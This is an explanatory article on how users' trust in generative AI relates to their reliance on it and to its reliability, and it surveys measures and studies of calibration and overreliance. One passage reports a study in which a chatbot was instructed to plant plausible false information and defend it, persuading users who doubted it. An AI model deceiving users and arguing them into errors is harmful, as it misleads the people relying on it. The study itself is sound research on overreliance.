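# Users' trust in generative AI: how perceived helpfulness, control and comfort shape reliance

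## Trust, reliance and reliability: what it means for trust to be calibrated

Generative AI models produce text, images, code or other material on request. The most widely used are large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from very large collections of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, as do AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision. False output from these models can read as smoothly as true output. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) recall Mata v. Avianca, in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions made up by an AI system.

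Research on user trust asks how people decide when to accept generative AI's output. Much of its vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from studies of autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, and from work in management and philosophy on trust between people. Users seem to decide largely by how useful they find a system, how much control they feel they have over it and how comfortable they are with it. None of these measures how often the system is right, so it helps to have separate words for what users feel, what they do and how well the system performs.

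### Attitude, behaviour and fact

The usual starting point is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automatic systems. It defines trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. A user relies on a system when they accept its answer, follow its advice or hand it a task, whatever they think of it. Reliability is how often the system is right or successful on a given kind of task. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same three-way distinction for language models, but calls the quality of the system "trustworthiness".

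Lee and See used a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to explain how trust, an attitude, leads to reliance, a behaviour. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to the behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a woman believes that a chatbot answered her tax questions correctly last year, so she expects it to serve her well again (trust). She intends to ask it about this year's return, and then she files what it tells her (reliance). Lee and See mention other factors that can intervene between trust and reliance, such as workload, confidence in one's own skill, lack of time to engage the system, and effort that outweighs the benefit.

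Trust and reliance do not always go together, so people's behaviour alone can give the wrong idea of how much they trust a system. A translator might expect mistakes on every page of her chatbot's work but use it every day because correcting a rough draft takes her less time than writing one. Her brother might think the same chatbot gives better advice on money than his bank, yet never act on it because he finds changing anything about his savings a chore.

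Cases like the translator's also occur in real workplaces. The software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) generally checked the code that LLMs gave them, but they increasingly centred their search for information on LLMs. The same people checked carefully and depended heavily, though their checking was not exactly scepticism. Trust and reliance can also diverge when trust falls. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when reported trust drops, reliance does not consistently drop to match. The evidence is thin, because only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, reliance fell less than the trust ratings did.

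Records of real conversations have the opposite limitation, since they show behaviour but not attitudes. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label what users did after a chatbot made a claim or recommendation that they could check. In 28.7% of 368,644 such exchanges, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. In the rest, users carried on, but not necessarily because they believed the answer. Some may have checked it elsewhere, and some may not have cared.

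### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Once trust and reliability are separate things, one can ask how well they match. Lee and See give three ways of describing the match.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people handle false output from language models, instead uses "undertrust" for the shortfall. That is probably the better word, since a user can trust a system too little without distrusting it.

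Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. If a new version of a model makes half as many errors and a user's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor.

Specificity is how much a user's trust changes when a system's reliability changes from one task or moment to another. Lee and See divide it into functional specificity, which concerns the parts and functions of a system, and temporal specificity, which concerns changes over time. If a chatbot summarises letters well but is unreliable at arithmetic, a user with high functional specificity trusts its summaries and doubts its calculations. A user with high temporal specificity trusts the chatbot less while its web search is down.

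Calibration alone is not enough. For example, a hypothetical model might be right 95% of the time on common facts and 60% of the time on obscure citations, while a user expects it to be right 80% of the time on both.

| Kind of question | Reliability | User's trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 95% | 80% | 15 points too low |
| Obscure citations | 60% | 80% | 20 points too high |
| Equal mix of both | 77.5% | 80% | 2.5 points too high |

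Over an equal mix of questions, the user looks almost perfectly calibrated, and their trust would match the system's average reliability exactly if four in seven questions concerned common facts. But their level of trust is well off for every individual question because it lacks functional specificity, meaning that it doesn't vary with the type of question.

Whether a uniform 80% trust leads a user to check too much or too little depends on how burdensome checking is. Suppose a check always exposes an error. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of error is greater than the burden of a check divided by the burden of a missed error. If a check is a tenth as burdensome as a missed error, the user should check anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which includes the citations (40%) but not the common facts (5%). A user who believes everything has a 20% chance of being wrong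 checks both, and the checks on common facts are, on balance, wasted effort. If a check is three tenths as burdensome as a missed error, the threshold rises to 30%. The citations are still worth checking, but the user checks nothing because 20% is below the threshold, and so misses 40 false citations in every hundred.

Writing trust as a percentage is a simplification, though there is some support for it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI with lay users, participants rated how much they trusted each of fifteen predictions and how accurate they thought it was. The two ratings correlated at .87, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they averaged 0.70 for trust and 0.72 for estimated accuracy. Participants may well have kept the ratings consistent on purpose, since they gave both for the same item. The close match also doesn't show whether their estimates of accuracy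 were correct.

People seem to hold some tasks to stricter standards than others. Participants in *CRiDiT* (2026), which tested a tool for tracking trust during use, would not accept errors in precise computation, classification or the details of sources, but tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions. This is close to functional specificity but not quite the same, because a user may insist on exact citations without having noticed that citations are where the model fails most.

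How much someone trusts a system and how well their trust tracks it look like separate questions. Older work on automation suggests that people who trust readily don't necessarily have poor resolution. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

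### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

The corresponding terms for behaviour apply to one output at a time. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output when the user would otherwise be wrong, so it does not include ignoring an answer the user already knows. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

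That last standard is demanding. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition that requires users to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but under this definition they are merely complying. Suppose the user in the example learns the true figures, 95% and 60%, and from then on accepts every factual answer and checks every citation. This policy is sensible, and their trust now fits each task, but they will still accept five false answers in every hundred factual ones. To avoid those, they would need some sign in the particular answer that it was wrong, or knowledge of their own.

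*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, points out that appropriate reliance depends on the user's confidence in their own judgement, the task and the available alternatives, as well as on trust in the system. If a model gives the right citation 60% of the time, a student who would find it 30% of the time does better to take the model's answer, but a librarian who would find it nearly every time does not. The two should therefore behave differently, even if their trust in the model is identical and perfectly calibrated.

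In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described the two failures for automation in general. They called overreliance *misuse*, which shows up as failure to monitor the machine or as biased decisions, and they called the neglect or underuse of automation *disuse*. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, though neither does so inevitably, for the reasons already given. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies the distinction to language models and adds that overreliance is typically unintentional.

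Disuse can be based on sound reasoning. Parasuraman and Riley blame much of it on false alarms, and on designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every thousand checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The system is right in about 95% of checks, but only about 2% of its alarms indicate a real fault. An operator who stops responding will eventually miss a real fault, but they are right to think that any given alarm is probably false. A chatbot's overall accuracy can mislead people in the same way if they apply it to the kind of question the chatbot answers worst.

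Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how that affects the people who must work with it. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so miscalibrated trust is not always the user's fault.

### What trust rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) explains why people in organisations trust one another, and it has greatly influenced research on trust in machines. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which comes one step before willingness in their chain. In both definitions, the person who trusts has something at stake.

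Mayer and colleagues say trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust and on how they perceive three qualities in the other party. *Ability* is skill within a specific domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to call on an important customer. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. These perceptions can vary independently. In the paper's example, a mentor who means well but does not understand the company may do a protégé's career real harm, while one who is able and honest but has no attachment to the protégé may not be safe to tell about one's mistakes.

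Lee and See adapt these three grounds for trust to machines by matching ability to a system's *performance* (what it does and has done), integrity to its *process* (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and benevolence to its *purpose* (why its designers made it). Fike and colleagues read them as perceived competence, alignment with the user's goals or ethical standards, and perceived legitimacy or institutional backing. Only ability bears directly on how often an answer is right. Knowledge of process can help indirectly, since someone who knows that a model writes citations from learned patterns, without looking them up, has reason to expect errors in them. Benevolence can lead users to trust a chatbot for the wrong reason, because neither a kind tone nor a well-meaning company makes the model any better at obscure citations.

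Philosophers have also tended to use benevolence to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), observed that people can still rely on those they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves, customers may have no choice but to use the same shop, and they may rely on thieves' and poisoners' fear of the security guard, or on the owner's concern for profits. Baier holds that to trust the owner, they must depend on the owner's good will towards them. The difference shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises later writers for mostly remembering betrayal and forgetting that Baier allowed for the milder case of being let down.

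People seem to rely on objects without trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a chair, which a person relies on not to collapse but, in the view of many philosophers, does not trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses the example of an alarm clock. Critics of Baier's account object that trust must be more than reliance on good will, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. People also seem able to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel any good will. Not all philosophers accept the distinction between trust and reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes "risk-assessment views", on which trusting people is just seeing little risk in relying on them.

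Lee and See's definition of trust is close to a risk-assessment view, and most experiments on chatbots use the word in that sense, though some philosophers think it is the wrong word for machines. Baier's distinction between trust and reliance still helps explain how users react. A broken clock merely annoys people, so a person who feels let down by a chatbot was probably counting on something like good will. That expectation had little to do with how reliable the system had been.

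### Warranted trust

Trust can also match reliability by luck. A user who believes every chatbot equally will be well calibrated if they happen to pick a good one. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from well-founded trust by looking at what causes the trust. It treats trust as always relative to a "contract", something specific the user expects of the system, such as correct answers or respect for privacy. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is *warranted* if that capability causes it, which means that trust would fall if someone made the system worse.

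A user may trust a model because its interface is well designed. Interface quality and model quality are somewhat correlated, since projects with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But this user would go on trusting the model if someone secretly degraded it. Their trust is therefore unwarranted even when the model is excellent, and in that case they may never find out. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) accepts that trust can therefore be appropriate without being warranted. Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that designers should try to prevent both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, rather than simply try to raise trust.

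The causal test is usefully stricter than calibration. Calibration compares a user's level of trust with the system's level of trustworthiness at one time, and the two can match by coincidence even if the user's trust never changes. Warranted trust has to change when the system's trustworthiness does, so a user whose trust has no resolution at all cannot have it.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the user has access to whatever separates the right cases from the wrong ones. In their example, a model chooses between two answers and is right half the time, which is no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, a user can tell which answers to accept, even though the model's overall accuracy is unchanged. If they are right, a user of the 95% and 60% model in the citation example gains more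 from learning where it fails than from any average, however accurate.

### What helpfulness, control and comfort could be evidence of

To apply the causal test to an impression that users go by, we can ask whether the impression would change if the system became less reliable.

Perceived helpfulness is the user's judgement that the system is useful to them, which may differ from the benefit it actually brings. This judgement could be fairly direct evidence of reliability when the user sees the results. A programmer who has run a chatbot's code for months and calls it helpful is summarising its track record, and would soon change their mind if the code got worse. Someone who asks about a medieval land dispute and never learns whether the answer was right can report only that it looked useful. The strength of perceived helpfulness as evidence of reliability therefore depends on feedback, meaning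 information from outside the system about whether its output was right.

Felt control is the user's sense of being able to steer, correct or stop the system, as distinct from the power to do so. At best, it is evidence of how many of the system's errors the user will catch, and it is hardly evidence of how many the system makes. If the model gets 40% of citations wrong and the user catches three quarters of the mistakes, 10% of the citations end up wrong in their work, which may be tolerable. If the user feels they would catch three quarters but actually catches one quarter, 30% end up wrong. Real control is partly a substitute for trust. Mayer and colleagues define trust without regard to the power to monitor or control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, past some point, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less they trust them. A user can therefore reasonably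 rely on a system they trust rather little if they have real control over it, but merely feeling in control does not justify that reliance.

Comfort is how at ease a user feels dealing with the system and leaving matters to it. It is usually the weakest of the three as evidence about reliability, because so many other things can produce it. Lee and See describe research in which the phrasing of a program's advice affected whom it appealed to. Dominant people liked "You should definitely do this", while submissive people liked "Perhaps you should do this". Comfort might deserve more weight if it came from long experience without mishap. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT frequently trusted it more, but that students with a deeper technical understanding were more cautious. A comparison between users cannot easily establish whether use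 led to trust or trust led to use. It is also hard to distinguish experience without mishap from experience in which nobody noticed the mishaps.

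## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by recording what people do with a system's advice. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

### Questionnaires

The most common questionnaire in this research is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues found that people who agreed with the trust statements tended to disagree with the distrust statements, and so treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. On that basis, some researchers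 reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve into a single score, while others report trust and distrust separately.

The choice between a single score and separate scores matters for users who are both confident and careful. Suppose a user gives a 6 to every trust and distrust statement. Reversing turns the five distrust ratings into 2s, and the average comes to 4.3. A user who has no opinion and ticks 4 throughout scores 4.0, so two people with very different views get nearly the same score. The evidence favours separate scores. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 participants interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy chatbots and self-driving cars, and the scale reached somewhat acceptable quality only when they dropped some items and treated trust and distrust as two dimensions.

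Jian and colleagues wrote their statements for automation in general. Researchers often reword them, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and rarely test the reworded version. This is risky because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called.

The six subscales of Körber's Trust in Automation scale (2019) cover the system's reliability and competence, how well people understand and can predict it, their familiarity with such systems, the intentions of its developers, their general propensity to trust, and their trust in the system itself. Researchers sometimes use only part of the scale. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's estimates of their own competence affect reliance, used only the subscales for propensity to trust and trust in the system. Rather limited evidence supported the scale's structure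 from the start. According to *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for robot research, Körber reported checks of consistency and validity but no follow-up test of how the items group together, and added two items after the analysis.

Alon and colleagues (2026) adapted Körber's questionnaire to generative AI and gave it to 2,169 adults. The original structure did not carry over. They then used exploratory factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together, and found three dimensions:

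- competence and reliability
- familiarity
- caution and awareness of uncertainty

The caution dimension came from the negatively worded items. These items were more consistent when the researchers left them in their original direction, and they seemed to measure a habit of checking output more than plain distrust. People with more experience of generative AI rated it higher on competence and familiarity, but experience was more weakly associated with caution. It seems, then, that people can think a chatbot very capable and still check its output. Reversing the negative items and combining them with the others into a single score hides this attitude.

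Negative wording could explain part of this result, because people often respond to negatively worded statements in a similar way whatever the statements are about, and that alone can make those items cluster. Alon and colleagues also present their new scale, TiAI, as a measure of "calibrated reliance". This claims too much for a questionnaire, since users' ratings alone cannot show how reliable the system is.

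Questionnaires of this kind also don't show which of a system's functions people trust, because people rate the system as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot's summaries but doubts its citations has to give one rating for "dependable", and may give the same rating as someone who half-trusts everything.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

To measure reliance, most experimenters use a two-step procedure. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. It allows three simple measures:

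- **Agreement rate** = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers
- **Switching rate** = answers changed to match the AI's ÷ answers that first differed from the AI's
- **Weight of advice** = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures reliance on advice about numerical estimates. If a tenant guesses that a fair rent is 1,000, a chatbot suggests 1,400 and the tenant settles on 1,100, the weight of advice is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the tenant ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it in full. The formula ignores direction, so a tenant who moves to 900 also gets 0.25, and it is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

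The agreement rate has a different problem because it counts answers the user would have given anyway. The switching rate avoids this by leaving out cases where the user's first answer already matched the advice. But none of the three measures accounts for whether the advice was right, so a high value could reflect good judgement or gullibility.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that do take it into account:

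- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the user switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the user kept their own correct answer ÷ cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. They exclude cases where the user's initial answer matched the AI's, because if the user keeps that answer, nobody can tell whose judgement they relied on.

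Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions. The user and the AI agree from the start on 30 of them, and 25 of those shared answers are right. They initially disagree on the other 70, with the following results.

| First answers | Questions | User switched | User held |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| User right, AI wrong | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3.

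Nearly all of this user's improvement came from deferring to an AI that was usually right, and very little came from noticing when it was wrong. The user looks successful on the simpler measures: their final answers match the AI's 84% of the time, they switched to its answer in 77% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose from 45% to 71%. But they switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (70%) as when it was right (80%). If they had switched at random in 77% of disagreements, they would have got about 43 of the 70 disputed questions right, compared with the 46 they got.

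The user would have done better to follow the AI every time, since the AI alone got 75 of the 100 right. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a user beats the AI only if they gain more correct answers by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice. Here the user gained 6 and lost 10.

Researchers have to read relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together, because a user who accepts every piece of advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Reporting only the first would make that user's reliance look perfect.

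Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 30% of the time, and kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong 72% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 39% and 69%, and only the rise from 30% to 39% was statistically significant. The researchers interpreted the 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. That seems too generous, because participants also kept their wrong answers 70% of the time when the AI was right, which means they mostly kept their answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

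The two-step procedure may itself discourage switching. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it, and Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this could explain the low rate of switching in their experiment. The procedure also differs from how people use chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval land dispute rarely writes down their own answer first, and may not have one, so neither ratio can be calculated for them.

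### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives a standard way to separate good judgement from a general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. The "signal" is that the AI is right. The hit rate *H* is how often the user adopts correct advice that contradicts their first answer, which is the same as relative AI reliance. The false-alarm rate *F* is how often they adopt wrong advice that contradicts it, which is one minus relative self-reliance. Two quantities follow:

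- **Sensitivity**: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- **Bias**: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who adopts right and wrong advice equally often, and it increases as the gap between those rates widens. Bias is negative for people who tend to take advice and positive for people who tend to refuse it.

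The user in the example has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.7, which gives a sensitivity of 0.32 and a bias of −0.68. This user accepts advice readily but is poor at telling right advice from wrong. If they had rejected wrong advice 80% of the time instead of 30%, their sensitivity would have been 1.68 and their bias zero.

Real participants seem to resist AI advice, unlike the compliant imaginary user. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, deepfakes and whether an offender would be rearrested. When the AI was right and contradicted them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong and contradicted them, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about +0.63, so these participants were hardly any better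 than the imaginary user at telling good advice from bad. The advice mostly came from classifiers that gave a verdict or a probability. A chatbot that gives fluent arguments for its answer might well produce a different bias.

Bias and poor sensitivity need different remedies. In one of the ten datasets, again on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, barely better than guessing. These people would have gained a lot by taking more advice, even with no improvement in their judgement. In another dataset, on the sentiment of book reviews, people and the AI were both right more than 80% of the time and bias was already close to neutral, so any further gain would have come mainly from better sensitivity.

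### What users could have achieved

Counting errors case by case can lead to contradictory conclusions. The user in the example accepted 14 wrong answers and rejected 10 right ones, which looks mainly like overreliance. Yet they would have scored higher by accepting everything, which suggests they relied on the AI too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published experiments. They trace it to a definition of appropriate reliance that confuses how often users follow the AI with whether they follow it in the right cases.

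Their framework separates the two by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker. It starts from the *reliance level*, the probability that the user follows the AI when the two disagree, and then uses four scores:

- The **baseline** is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
- The **benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers, knows how these relate to the truth, and picks the better answer.
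- The **constrained benchmark** is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the user did.
- The **actual score** is what the user achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, so a loss of 1 equals the most an ideal person could gain by combining the two sources.

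In the example, the baseline is 75, the score from always following the AI. If the ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right, the benchmark would be 95, because only the five shared errors would remain. The user followed the AI in 54 of the 70 disagreements. With that many followed, the highest possible score is 91, from accepting all 50 correct AI answers and only 4 wrong ones. The user scored 71.

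| Source of loss | Questions lost | As a share of the 20 available |
|---|---|---|
| Following the AI too often | 95 − 91 = 4 | 0.2 |
| Following it on the wrong occasions | 91 − 71 = 20 | 1.0 |

The total of 1.2 is above 1 because the user did worse than the baseline. Telling this user to trust the AI a little less would address the smaller problem.

A benchmark of 95 is probably unfair to the user, since some of the AI's errors may be impossible to spot. Guo and colleagues have the same problem with real data, because they can't estimate how predictable an error was when every case is a different piece of text. They report results that assume full predictability, then check them against a less demanding benchmark that groups similar cases together. The choice of benchmark can change whether a user appears to rely on the AI too much or too little. The example user follows the AI slightly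 too often compared with an ideal person who always knows who is right, but too seldom compared with one who knows only the averages and would therefore always follow the AI.

A user who accepts every AI answer has zero discrimination loss because there is only one way to follow the AI every time. All of their loss counts as reliance loss, even if they cannot tell which answers are wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.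 In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that participants could hardly have beaten it by combining its judgement with their own, even if they had relied on it ideally.

### Signs of overreliance in conversation

All of these measures suit tasks made up of separate questions, each with a right answer. A conversation with a chatbot may take many turns to produce a summary or a plan, and it can be hard to tell which turn introduced an error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people behave during the conversation.

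Researchers had 77 people do three kinds of task with a chatbot built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it if challenged. They planted 11 errors for the article and 20 for the trip, and measured overreliance on those tasks as the share of these errors that remained in the participant's final work. For the ranking, they measured how much worse a participant did with the chatbot than without it, judged against an expert ranking.

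A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar stretches. This gave 154 clusters. Of these, 54 passed checks on a separate set of data, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance. The researchers drew five patterns from these.

| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
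|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, unedited | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Starting the task | No distinctive pattern | Reading the task closely before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot | Going back to it for each item in the ranking | Reading its answer, then ranking independently |
| Editing | Quick scrolling to obvious places, then pasting long blocks | Small changes at precise points |
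| Hesitating | A long pause, then writing and rewriting a question to the chatbot | No distinctive pattern |

Participants who paused and asked a follow-up question could still end up accepting the chatbot's error, which is surprising because such hesitation looks like scepticism. Some did doubt the chatbot and raised sensible objections, such as that there is no air on the moon. But they put their doubts to the same chatbot that had misled them, and it persuaded them. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it and "it convinced me". This affects how to read records of real conversations, such as those in which Biswas and Lin counted users who disputed a chatbot's answer or asked for support. Such a challenge shows doubt at that moment, but the user may still end up accepting the error.

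Some of the other associations are less informative than they look. Someone who pastes a whole summary unedited keeps every error in it, more or less by definition, so heavy pasting is partly a measure of the outcome itself. Each stretch of behaviour also received the overreliance score for the whole task, so it is hard to tell whether a particular pause or paste did any harm. Most of the patterns appeared in only one kind of task, with the exception of close reading at the start, which appeared in both the summary and trip tasks.

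Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a 15-minute limit, low motivation or ignorance of chatbots' weaknesses could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. The patterns are probably best treated as reasons to look more closely. Pasting a long passage is sensible when the passage is correct, and this experiment could not show how often the same behaviour accompanies good results because the chatbot always had errors to pass on.

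### How well questionnaires predict behaviour

Trust scores predict reliance only moderately at best, so researchers can't measure one in place of the other. Kopka (2025) and four co-authors developed a questionnaire on trust in health advice from AI and tested it with 385 people in the UK, who received such advice about symptoms. Trust scores had a correlation of 0.37 with whether people actually relied on the advice, so they accounted for about 14% of the variation in reliance. They correlated more strongly, at 0.67, with scores on another trust questionnaire.

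The link between trust and reliance was far weaker in the hotel review experiment. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants four questions about their trust in the AI and estimated how strongly the answers predicted each ratio, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The coefficients, 0.06 for relative AI reliance and −0.05 for relative self-reliance, were statistically significant but tiny. Kopka's questionnaire may have predicted reliance better because it was about one particular kind of advice, but the tasks and analyses differ too much for a direct comparison.

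In the hotel experiment, people with more trust were slightly more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. In signal detection terms, trust seems to have shifted their bias (how readily they accepted advice) without improving their sensitivity (how well they told right advice from wrong). A trust questionnaire could in principle predict exactly how often someone will follow an AI without predicting whether they will follow it when its advice is right.

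Inferring trust from reliance is also risky, because people may rely on a system they doubt. A translator, for example, may use a chatbot's rough drafts without trusting them. In an experiment, participants may also accept an answer because they are tired or would have guessed the same thing. Scharowski and colleagues therefore argue that studies that record only reliance do not measure trust.

When an experiment measures both trust and reliance, one measurement can affect the other. Answering questions about a topic can change how people then behave, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) investigated whether trust questionnaires affect people's later dependence on AI in this way. Schemmer and colleagues asked about trust only after the last review. That order prevents the trust questions from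 affecting reliance, but participants' earlier behaviour may influence their trust ratings. Someone who has repeatedly accepted an AI's advice may conclude that they must have trusted it.

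## Perceived helpfulness: when a system seems more useful than it is

Whether people take up a new tool depends largely on whether they expect it to be useful. Fred Davis built this idea into his 1989 technology acceptance model, which information systems researchers have used ever since. He defined perceived usefulness as how much a person believes a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use as how much they believe using it would be free of effort. Among 152 users of office software, perceived usefulness was more strongly linked to use than perceived ease of use was. Ease of use seemed to matter mainly because it made a program seem more useful.

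Davis's questions were about working faster, getting more done and doing the job better. They did not cover whether the program gave right answers, which hardly applies to a text editor. Generative AI can easily seem useful in these ways and still give wrong answers. A chatbot can draft a market report in a minute, and the draft seems useful whether or not its figures are true.

Evidence linking usefulness to trust in generative AI is less direct. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* surveyed 115 students in Edinburgh about seven qualities of the chatbot. Perceived expertise and ethical risk predicted overall trust best. Ease of use had a weaker effect, and human-likeness and reputation had no significant effect. Expertise differs slightly from usefulness, but both are judgements about what the system can do for the student.

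The students' trust also depended on the task. It was highest for coding and summarising and among the lowest for generating citations, which ChatGPT was known to make up. Yet confidence in its citations correlated more closely with overall trust than confidence in any other task did. The researchers interpret this as automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. The correlation may instead be stronger because students differed more in their confidence in citations. If nearly all of them trust the chatbot with code, their ratings for code barely distinguish trusting students from wary ones.

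### When usefulness is evidence of reliability

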